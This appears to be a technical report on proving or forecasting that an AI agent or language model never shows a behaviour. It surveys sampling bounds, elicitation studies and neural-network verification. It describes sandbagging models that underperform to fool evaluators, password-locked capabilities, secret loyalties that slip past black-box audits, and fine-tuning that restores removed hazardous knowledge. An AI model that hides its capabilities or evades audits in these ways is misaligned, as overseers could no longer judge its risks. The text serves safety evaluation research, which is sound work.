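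This grid would also support a weaker conclusion than the one-dimensional grid. A condition can be one unit away from its nearest grid point in all ten inputs. If p(c) can change by 0.01 per unit in each input, the addition in step 3 rises from 1% to 10%. Ten is also a small number of inputs for a prompt. If each step of a demonstration takes ten numbers to describe, a 15-step prompt contains 150 numbers.

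Random sampling avoids this explosion because the rule of three does not depend on the number of inputs. With 3,000 clean runs, the average rate is below 0.1% whether the prompt has one number or 150. But X could still occur every time in a region that makes up less than 0.1% of the draws, and when a prompt has many numbers, such a region can cover a wide range of each one. If a prompt has ten numbers and the tester draws each evenly from 0 to 100, the prompts in which every number is below 50 make up 1/2¹⁰ of the total, or just under 0.1%, so an agent could do X on all of them without exceeding the bound.

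An optimiser is often the most efficient way to find X, but a failed search does not give an upper bound either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that optimisers can miss a behaviour because they search the wrong kind of input or stop before reaching the best input.

### Where the limit on change has to come from

The tester cannot get the limit from the test runs, because it also applies to untested conditions. If the rate rises from 0 to 10% between neighbouring targets two units apart, the limit must be at least 0.05 per unit, but it may be higher. The steepest observed change therefore gives only a lower bound, and the tester needs an upper bound.

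Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) make the same point about control engineering methods in *GenCtrl*. They rejected several of these methods for language and image models because the methods assume a Lipschitz constant, an assumption nobody can verify without seeing inside the model.

There is also evidence that small changes to a language model's prompt can have large effects. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests in ways not meant to get round the safety training, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. Unlike target returns, worded prompts do not lie on a numerical scale, so this result does not show that small changes to a target return can have similarly large effects. But it does make it unreasonable to assume gradual change without a specific argument.

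That argument has to come from the weights, which determine how strongly the network's output can respond to its input, or from an architecture that restricts this response. The layer normalisation in the Decision Transformer is a small example of an architectural restriction, since it maps all very large targets to almost the same internal values. A tester who proves a limit on single actions still has to extend it to the whole episode. A slight difference in steering can determine which side of a pillar the robot passes, and the two routes may be completely different from then on.

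### Extrapolating from the worst conditions found

Instead of proving a bound, a tester can try to forecast how the highest rate will grow as users try more conditions. Jones and colleagues developed a method for language models that uses only the most dangerous inputs in the test. It works in five steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
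2. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected from users.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the probability is 10⁻² for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A tester who ran each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not see the behaviour, but it becomes a practical concern at 100,000 prompts.

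Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated prompts per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time. They also varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular use and forecast how often the model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

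The method's estimates are too low in a third of cases, so they are not upper bounds, and Jones and colleagues present them as forecasts. The method rests on three assumptions. Users' prompts must come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which excludes users who adapt to the model's answers. The ten highest probabilities must already follow the pattern of the extreme cases. That pattern must also continue in larger deployments, which Jones and colleagues checked only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

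The delivery robot violates the second assumption. Suppose the tester draws 50 targets from the recorded returns and learns the exact rate at each. In about 60% of such sweeps, none of the targets is 40. The ten highest rates will then almost certainly all be 0.2%, from targets of 90, and the best forecast is that the worst rate stays at 0.2% however many targets users try, although the rate at a target of 40 is 90%. When recordings come from a few distinct sources, the highest rate can jump at the first condition that singles out one source, with no earlier rise for the method to extrapolate.

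The method also can't be used after a clean black-box sweep, because it needs ten probabilities above zero and every estimate is zero. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model's output. When they had to estimate them by sampling, they took 100 answers per prompt, and 500 if fewer than ten prompts had shown the behaviour. The method therefore suits testers who can see the probability of each action, or who have already seen X a few times.

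### Measuring very small probabilities

When measuring how rare X is would take too many ordinary runs, a tester can make X more common and correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a language model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose an agent does X in one run in 10,000 and its altered version does X in half of its runs, always through the same sequence of actions. Each sighting then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 runs of the altered version, about 250 sightings add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original agent's rate. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

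The technique relies on the altered model producing every version of X that the original can. If half of the original's occurrences follow a second route that the altered model almost never takes, 500 runs will probably miss that route and the estimate will be half the true rate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the original model into the altered one. The technique measures p(c) for one condition at a time, so it helps with small thresholds but not with a large C. It also can't be used in a black-box test, because it changes the activity inside the network.

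*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of X using only prompts, answers and a score for how severe each answer is. The method starts with random prompts and keeps the fraction with the most severe answers. It makes small random changes to the numbers that generated those prompts, rejecting any change that takes the answer's severity below the current level. It then raises the level and repeats the process. If each round keeps the top 10%, and after three rounds 40% of the prompts reach the level that counts as X, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.0004.

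They applied this to two wasteful behaviours, extremely long answers and endless repetition. The method produced severe cases with as few as 200 runs in ten openly available models and, for long answers, also in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with how the random prompts were generated, so Eshra and colleagues recommend using them to compare models under a common standard and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

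For an agent, this method needs a score that rises before X occurs. Closeness to the forbidden area might work as the score if the robot cuts corners more and more closely. It would not help if the robot follows one of two separate routes, because no ordinary route comes closer to the forbidden area than any other. The search would have no near misses to guide it, so finding the forbidden route would again depend on luck.

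### Which outcomes prompts can reach

Control engineers ask which states a system can reach under any permitted input. If X were outside this *reachable set*, the every-condition claim would hold. Cheng and colleagues bring this idea to language and image models. They divide the possible outcomes into N categories, draw inputs at random from a distribution that the tester chooses, and record which categories appear. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of error, the record includes every category whose probability is at least p, provided that the number of runs is at least the larger of N and

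log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With two categories, X and not X, a 5% chance of error and p = 0.01, this comes to 368 runs, while the rule of three gives 299. The first figure is higher because Cheng and colleagues guard against missing any of the N categories. With one category (N = 1), their formula is the same as the rule of three. With 20 categories, it gives 597 runs.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the model, such as smoothness or a particular architecture, but it covers less than the word "reachable" suggests. The calculation discards any category with a probability below p, so an outcome's absence shows only that random inputs from the tester's distribution rarely produce it. If one target in 10,000 always brings out X, X is reachable in the ordinary sense, but 368 random targets will probably not reveal it. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to a different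 distribution of inputs, and that the tester is responsible for choosing a suitable one.

One of their experiments shows how much this choice matters. They asked three small language models for stories at different levels of formality and gave feedback over five turns. When the first request contained no examples, none of the models could produce every level of formality from at least 90% of the opening messages. When it contained five examples, two of the three could. A tester who used only requests without examples would have recorded some levels as unreachable for those two models, although the same weights produced them when the prompt included examples.

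Cheng and colleagues also extend the method to different starting points, which in their work are the opening messages of a conversation. They look for outcomes that the user can reach from nearly all of them, which suits someone who wants to control a model. To show that X is absent, the tester instead needs a list of everything the agent can reach from at least one starting point. If the robot can enter the forbidden area from only 5% of its starting positions, the area drops out of the set that Cheng and colleagues calculate, even though a safety claim has to cover those positions.

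## What capability elicitation in language models has shown

Evaluators of language models face much the same problem as the tester of a steerable robot. They want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, but they can try only a few of the prompts that users might write. *Elicitation* is the effort to make a model show a behaviour or capability it has. The best result from the prompts tried is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because an untried prompt might get a better one. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

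Researchers test elicitation methods by hiding a capability in a model and measuring how much of it the methods recover. This resembles the recovery check for a sweep, except that the experimenters planted the behaviour themselves. Some methods go beyond prompts. In *fine-tuning*, the evaluator changes the model's weights by training it further on a small number of new examples.

### Possessing and exhibiting a capability

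In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. In their example of translating words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator if the model possesses it but the evaluator doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

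These definitions fit the absence claim if C is the set of reasonable prompts. A model exhibits a capability if its success rate is high under the prompts people normally use, and possesses it if the rate is high under at least one prompt in C. To show that the model does not possess the capability, an evaluator must show that the rate is not high under any prompt in C, which Greenblatt and colleagues describe as difficult. They cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues (2022) in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who always began with that introduction would have underestimated those models.

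### Control tokens

The language models most like a Decision Transformer are those trained with *control tokens*, markers that label the text around them. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. A program scored every sentence, for example with a classifier for toxic language, and put a "good" marker before each sentence whose score reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence after their markers, and at test time the user starts with the good marker. Korbak and colleagues note the similarity to the Decision Transformer, where the user asks for a high return instead. Their marker is simpler than a return-to-go because it has only two values and rates one sentence rather than everything still to come.

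The good marker lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 after ordinary training to 0.0011, on a scale where 1 is certainly toxic, even though the toxic text was still in the training data. The reweighting formula explains why the score does not reach zero. Suppose 1% of the sentences are toxic, and the classifier marks a tenth of these as good and never flags a harmless one. Toxic sentences then make up about 0.1% of the sentences marked good, and an ideal model asked for good text produces them at that rate.

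Other parts of the prompt still matter. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output, then gave it the most effective ones as examples for the next round. Scores for bad output rose over ten rounds with no clear plateau. On toxic language and leaked personal data, the model with markers still did better than the ordinary one, by up to a factor of ten.

Tests with control tokens leave the same gap as tests with return tokens. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that covers these experiments, reports that the program around the model sets the probability of both markers to zero when it generates non-toxic text. The model therefore cannot write a bad marker partway through and continue in that style. A tester who controls the program can remove this block and enter the bad marker, just as they can enter a low target return.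 The score of 0.0011 supports a claim about the model's default behaviour, but the same weights also learned to write the bad sentences.

Developers have continued to work on such labels. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a tag into unsafe passages during training and then steering the model away from continuations that are likely to produce the tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the label is the web address of a document's source. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic, and it also did so, to a lesser extent, in a standard model trained without these labels. An evaluator who lists only the controls a developer built on purpose can therefore miss others that work.

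### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted models whose hidden capability they could measure exactly. They trained each model to imitate a strong policy when the prompt contained a password and a weak policy when it did not. Most of the strong policies were 7-billion-parameter models with extra training on the task, and the weak ones came from less capable models, mostly with 1 billion parameters. The model's score with the password served as a ceiling. They then fine-tuned the model without using the password and checked how close its score came to that ceiling.

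The main experiments covered four tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 cases where the model has to explain a bug in code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as demonstrations for programming and mathematics, and reference answers for the other two tasks.

On the three tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, which is multiple choice, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete written answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a choice of letter. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants at every step.

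The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below its own ceiling, no matter how many demonstrations it received. On the bug explanations, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate the reference answers well. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Based on these results, Greenblatt and colleagues think such a test supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

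Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one category of problem restored performance in every category, and when a model was locked on both code and mathematics, training on either one unlocked both. This transfer occurred even when each subject had its own password, although the results varied between subjects on MMLU. However, fine-tuning was not very effective when the demonstrations came from subjects outside the locked set, where the model was not underperforming.

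An evaluator may be able to recognise a good answer without being able to write one. In that case, the model has to produce its own attempts, and the evaluator rewards the good ones. One of the methods that Greenblatt and colleagues tried was expert iteration, which works as follows:

1. The model answers 640 problems, once each.
2. The evaluator scores the answers and keeps the best 64.
3. The model trains on these 64, and the procedure starts again.

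After 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and bug explanation if the weak policy started out good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak policy rarely found a correct solution. When the weak policy was a fixed random distribution over tokens, the reward had nothing to reinforce. The limit is the same as in a sweep. Fifty rounds produce 32,000 answers, and if a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, the chance of seeing even one is about 3%.

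Greenblatt and colleagues added most of these locks to models that were already trained, so the locks may be shallow. They therefore also trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start, on a task of applying simple functions in sequence. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still only a small number of demonstrations. An offline-trained agent is closer to this second design, since it learns to connect behaviour with its target return throughout training.

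### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

Che and colleagues studied *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biological knowledge, which gave them 65 models at various stages. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of *tampering*, which changes the weights or the activity inside the network. The table shows the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test for the original model and for four of the eight methods. Guessing gives about 25%.

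| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that RR had removed the biology knowledge, but tampering restored nearly all of it. TAR resisted both prompts and tampering, but the TAR models struggled to write fluent text, so they had lost much more than biology knowledge. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples.

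Che and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning could stand in for prompts that nobody has thought of yet. For each model, they compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat the prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a separate attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team, on 60 of them. All 65 models come from the same original model, so the results may differ for others.

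In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test at the same institute. *Sandbagging* means performing below one's true ability in an evaluation. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. One model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks unless given a password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The other three were benign. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

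The blue team had 160 person-hours to work with prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, but it judged only one model correctly. It suspected all three benign models and declared only Cedar, which was not benign, fit for use. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did when the prompt changed, so the size of the improvement did not show which models were benign.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For each task, it trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's score rose above its password-unlocked score every time, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It missed Oak because it ran out of time to train on capture-the-flag exercises. A later analysis found that one demonstration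 would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

The blue team trained Oak on other tasks, but this had no effect on its capture-the-flag score. A demonstration from a science test raised Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 points. This agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found. Cedar was underperforming on the science test and Oak was not, so for Oak the demonstration came from outside the locked set. An evaluator who doesn't know which behaviour is hidden may easily train on the wrong task.

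Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also recovered nothing. Taylor and colleagues note that this method had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), which also found that a few demonstrations can unlock a model. They attribute the difference to the training data, which in the earlier studies was often much closer to the tasks under test. They could not estimate how often any method succeeds, because they had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round. They recommend that developers fine-tune on the evaluation task itself to remove possible sandbagging, since removing it was easier than detecting it in their experiments.

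Black-box audits also did badly in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, where Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician. Fixed sets of test prompts never exposed the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, and the detection rate rose to at most 17% when the auditor knew the politician but nothing else about the loyalty.

### A developer's worst-case test

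In 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to decide whether to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity by training it with rewards, using OpenAI's own methods. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

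On one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its capability. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the approximate score of human experts. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's strongest comparison model, on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On a set of external biology tests, the two models scored about the same.

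Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues then tried having the model imitate a stronger one, as well as two ways of choosing among several attempts, but no method added more than four percentage points. They attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. "High" is the company's threshold for significantly increased risk of severe harm.

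### Whether failed fine-tuning gives an upper bound

An evaluator whose best fine-tuned model solves 40% of the problems can conclude that no user will get more than 40% only by assuming that their own elicitation was at least as strong as anything a user will do. The evaluator's results cannot establish this assumption, because it is about other people's methods.

The assumption that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what users can elicit is most plausible when they can only write prompts, because they then have a weaker tool than an evaluator with access to the weights. The results of Che and colleagues support this for most of their models. But the secret attack beat fine-tuning on 5 of 65 models, or about 8%, and the original model did better with the best prompt than with any tampering, so the estimate is sometimes too low.

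The assumption is harder to defend when the weights are public, because users can fine-tune too, with better data and methods not yet invented. Wallace and colleagues say their result may fall short of the maximum because their training set was small and left out some skills, they gave the model only basic tools, and they did not restore the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also estimate that an attacker who could try each professional-level exercise 367 times would solve 75% of the exercises at least once.

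An evaluator can test an elicitation method by password-locking a capability in a copy of the model and trying to unlock it. If the method fails on the copy, its failure on the original is little evidence that the original lacks the capability. Success on the copy is only limited evidence that the method would work on the original. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both warn that a capability hidden by a password lock may be easier to elicit than one hidden for some other reason. The lock is a simple rule, and the strong behaviour is unusually prominent in the model because the experimenters have just trained it.

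### Whether fine-tuning teaches the behaviour

The opposite objection to fine-tuning is that a model that does X after training on examples of X may have learned X from those examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between training that makes behaviours the model could already reach more likely and training that adds new ones. The type of training does not settle which has happened, because demonstrations may only bring out existing behaviour or may teach something new, and training with rewards may only amplify what the model already did.

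The most direct control is a model known to lack the hidden capability. The blue team gave the same single demonstrations to a small, benign reference model, and its score on one group of reasoning problems rose by 10 percentage points. Training the reference model on a programming example raised its score on those problems by the same amount. A 10-point rise in a suspect model is therefore not evidence of sandbagging, and transfer to other tasks did not identify a sandbagger either.

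Limiting the number of examples also helps, since a model can learn less from one demonstration than from a thousand. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single update on 64 examples restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. It seems unlikely that one update could teach that much biology from nothing. But in an analysis after the blind test, Taylor and colleagues found a task where one example was enough to teach the whole solution. In their version of tic-tac-toe, the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

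Experimenters who have the password can compare the gain from using it with the gain from fine-tuning. Oak improved by 13 points with its password and by about 35 with fine-tuning, so much of the gain from fine-tuning came from something other than removing the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues instead fine-tuned the locked models on the weak policy's own answers, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training on bad answers is unlikely to add new skill, so these small gains probably came from capability the models already had.

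Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training examples. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on the i-th example just before it trains on that example, and L the average loss of the finished model on new examples. If losses are in bits, the information absorbed from n examples is

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

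with the sum running over the n examples. Take multiple-choice questions on which a model begins with a loss of 2 bits and ends with 0.2. If the loss drops suddenly after five examples, the sum is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits, however many examples follow. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the sum is about 900 bits. The small figure suggests that the model already had the capability and needed only a signal to use it.

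Donoway and colleagues develop the measure with proofs and toy examples, and its value depends on the training method as well as the model. A small value is also inconclusive. They show that a single example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about a rule, so a model may learn a simple new rule, such as turning left instead of right at a junction, from very little data. If X requires only such a rule, the measure may not show whether a robot already had the behaviour or has just learned it.

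Whether fine-tuning elicits a behaviour or teaches it also matters less if users can fine-tune the model themselves, because the danger is the same either way. If they can only choose a prompt or a target return, the evaluator needs to know what the model can already do with its existing weights.

### What carries over to agents

The lower-bound argument also applies to agents. The finding that a method should match the hidden behaviour applies too, because fine-tuning on unrelated recordings may not affect a behaviour that appears only at one target return. But most of these experiments test what a model *can* do, while a claim that a behaviour is absent is about what an agent *does*. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers and did not test tendencies.

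The delivery robot needs the same skills to drive through the forbidden area as to drive anywhere else. If the robot takes the forbidden route after fine-tuning on a recording of that route, the evaluator has learned mainly that the robot can drive. The result doesn't give p(c) for the robot that users will receive, which has different weights. Elicitation is more informative when X requires a skill of its own, such as opening a locked cupboard.

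A Prompt-DT prompt that shows a drive through the forbidden area can supply the route being tested for, much as a French dictionary in a prompt can supply a language model with French words. To check whether the agent learned the route in training, the tester can cut the recording off just before the forbidden part, or give the full prompt to a second agent trained on similar recordings without X. If the forbidden route follows in 60% of runs with the first agent and 55% with the second, copying from the prompt explains most of the first agent's result. If the second figure is 2%, the first agent probably learned the route in training. If users can supply such a prompt, it belongs in C, and the forbidden drive counts against the absence claim wherever the agent learned it.

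Continuous actions make training with rewards harder. An evaluator can sample many different answers to the same question from a language model and pick the best. An agent trained on squared error gives only one action for each input, so the evaluator has to add random noise to get any variation. Small random changes to a robot's motor commands will seldom take it all the way along another route.

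Running an agent is also slow. Expert iteration took 32,000 answers per task, which a computer can generate quickly, but one robot that takes ten minutes per delivery would need 222 days to make 32,000 deliveries. A search that rewards forbidden behaviour would be dangerous on a physical robot. Fine-tuning on recordings avoids live runs during training, but the evaluator still has to run the agent to measure the result, preferably in a simulator.

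Testers who have an agent's recordings have one advantage over the blue team. They can use the returns and openings recorded with X as a list of likely passwords.

The experiments by Greenblatt, Che, Taylor, Wallace and their colleagues all used language models, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable test on return-conditioned agents. The sweeps by Tanaka and colleagues and by Yang and Zhang measured how closely returns follow targets, but included no planted behaviour for a blind tester to find. Li and Zitnik's agent would suit such a test because its avoidance flag already works like a password. One team could fix the flag at 1 and give the agent to a second team, which would try to make it enter the forbidden boxes using goals, starting states and fine-tuning. Setting the flag to 0 would then show how much the second team had missed.

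## Getting an upper bound from the weights

If fine-tuning an agent's weights fails to bring out a behaviour X, X may still occur under a condition nobody has tried. But the agent's weights determine what it does under every condition, including untested ones, so a tester who can read them can sometimes prove that X never occurs, even when the agent accepts infinitely many conditions.

Suppose an agent accepts any target return r between 0 and 1, and does X exactly when this number is positive:

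m(r) = 2·ReLU(r − 0.4) − 4·ReLU(r − 0.5) + 2·ReLU(r − 0.6) − 0.1

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Many neural networks consist of layers of such units, joined by weighted sums. A tester who tries the targets 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 never sees X, because m is −0.1 at all six. But between 0.4 and 0.6, m rises to a peak of 0.1 and falls back, so the agent does X at every target between 0.45 and 0.55. If the last constant were −0.3, the peak would be −0.1 and the agent would never do X, but the six tests would not show X in either case.

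The formula distinguishes the two agents. Each ReLU has one kink, where its slope changes, and the kinks are at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Between neighbouring kinks, m is a straight line, so it reaches its highest value at one end. The maximum of m must therefore be at a kink or at one of the endpoints, 0 and 1.

| Target r | m(r) with constant −0.1 | m(r) with constant −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
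| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Five calculations settle the question for every target in the range. Most methods that use the weights do less. Some only find X faster than black-box tests, and others estimate how often it occurs, under assumptions that may be false. A true upper bound requires a proof, and so far researchers have proved one only for small networks or narrow claims.

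### Searching with the weights

A gradient search calculates how m changes with r and moves r in the direction that increases m. In the example, the slope is zero below 0.4 and above 0.6, so a search that starts at 0.2 or 0.8 doesn't move. A search from a random target has a 20% chance of starting on the slope that leads to the peak and so finding X, compared with 10% for a single random test. If the search fails, the peak may still exist.

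A yearly competition for verification software provides some evidence of how much gradient search misses. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have across that range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, found 1,007 violations by gradient search. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182, although it entered more of the benchmarks. Another entry, SobolBox, is a black-box tool that samples inputs and refines the most extreme ones. When it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, but its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

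A tester can also make small random changes to the weights and watch for X. In the example, changing the constant from −0.3 to −0.1 produces X, although the original agent never does it. Seeing X in an altered agent therefore does not prove anything about the original, and fine-tuning has the same problem. It can still suggest conditions to test, such as those around 0.5, where the altered agent does X.

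### Bounding the output over a whole range

Checking every kink is impractical in a large network. Each ReLU can be on (positive) or off (zero), so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Verification tools instead use *bound propagation*, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network and calculates limits on the output.

The simplest version tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit. For targets from 0 to 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.6, the second between 0 and 0.5, and the third between 0 and 0.4. With the constant −0.3, m can then be at most

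2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0 + 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7

This bound is correct but far above the true maximum of −0.1, because it combines values that the three units never take at the same target.

A better version bounds each unit by a straight line in r. Between 0 and 1, the first ReLU never exceeds 0.6r, the third never exceeds 0.4r, and the second never falls below 0.5(r − 0.5). Substituting these lines gives

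m(r) ≤ 1.2r − 2(r − 0.5) + 0.8r − 0.3 = 0.7

The slope of 0.5 in the line for the second unit is a choice. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but 0 and 1 would both give 1.7 again. α,β-CROWN uses gradient methods to find good slopes.

Since 0.7 is still positive, the tool splits the range, say at r = 0.5, and bounds each half separately. In the lower half, the second and third units are always off and the first never exceeds 0.2r, so m is at most 0.4r − 0.3, which is never above −0.1. In the upper half, the first two units are always on and the third never exceeds 0.8(r − 0.5), so m is at most 0.1 − 0.4r, which is also never above −0.1. Because m is negative in both halves, one split is enough to prove that the agent never does X.

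With the constant −0.1, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.1 in each half, reached at r = 0.5 in both. The tool runs the network there and finds X. On larger networks, it continues splitting until it finds a proof or a violation, or runs out of time. It can split the input range, as here, or treat one ReLU's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. Similar calculations can bound how fast the output changes, and a tester needs that bound to cover the inputs between the points in a grid of tests.

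### Why exact verification is hard

Deciding whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a method that answered the question quickly for every network would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A network can represent the list by taking each variable as an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) then outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which the property rules out. An allowed input that makes every clause true exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has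 a solution, so a verifier that can determine whether such an input exists can also solve 3-SAT.

Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark built this way, with up to 100 variables. Its designer knew the right answer to each problem in advance, so the benchmark can also expose errors in the tools.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases. Many practical networks are easier because most of their units may stay on or stay off throughout the range of interest, but a tester cannot assume this about a particular agent.

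### What current tools can verify

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in the rest. SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without splitting, proved 544. The following benchmarks give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the tool has to prove |
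|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice over ranges of aircraft states |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to one image |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after tiny changes to one image |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety in every state within stated limits |
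| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | Stability within a region |

The benchmarks pair large networks with narrow properties. One uses a network with 138 million parameters, and in some of its problems only one pixel of an image changes. Properties that cover a whole space of states are closer to a claim that a behaviour is absent, but the benchmarks pair them only with networks of at most a few thousand parameters.

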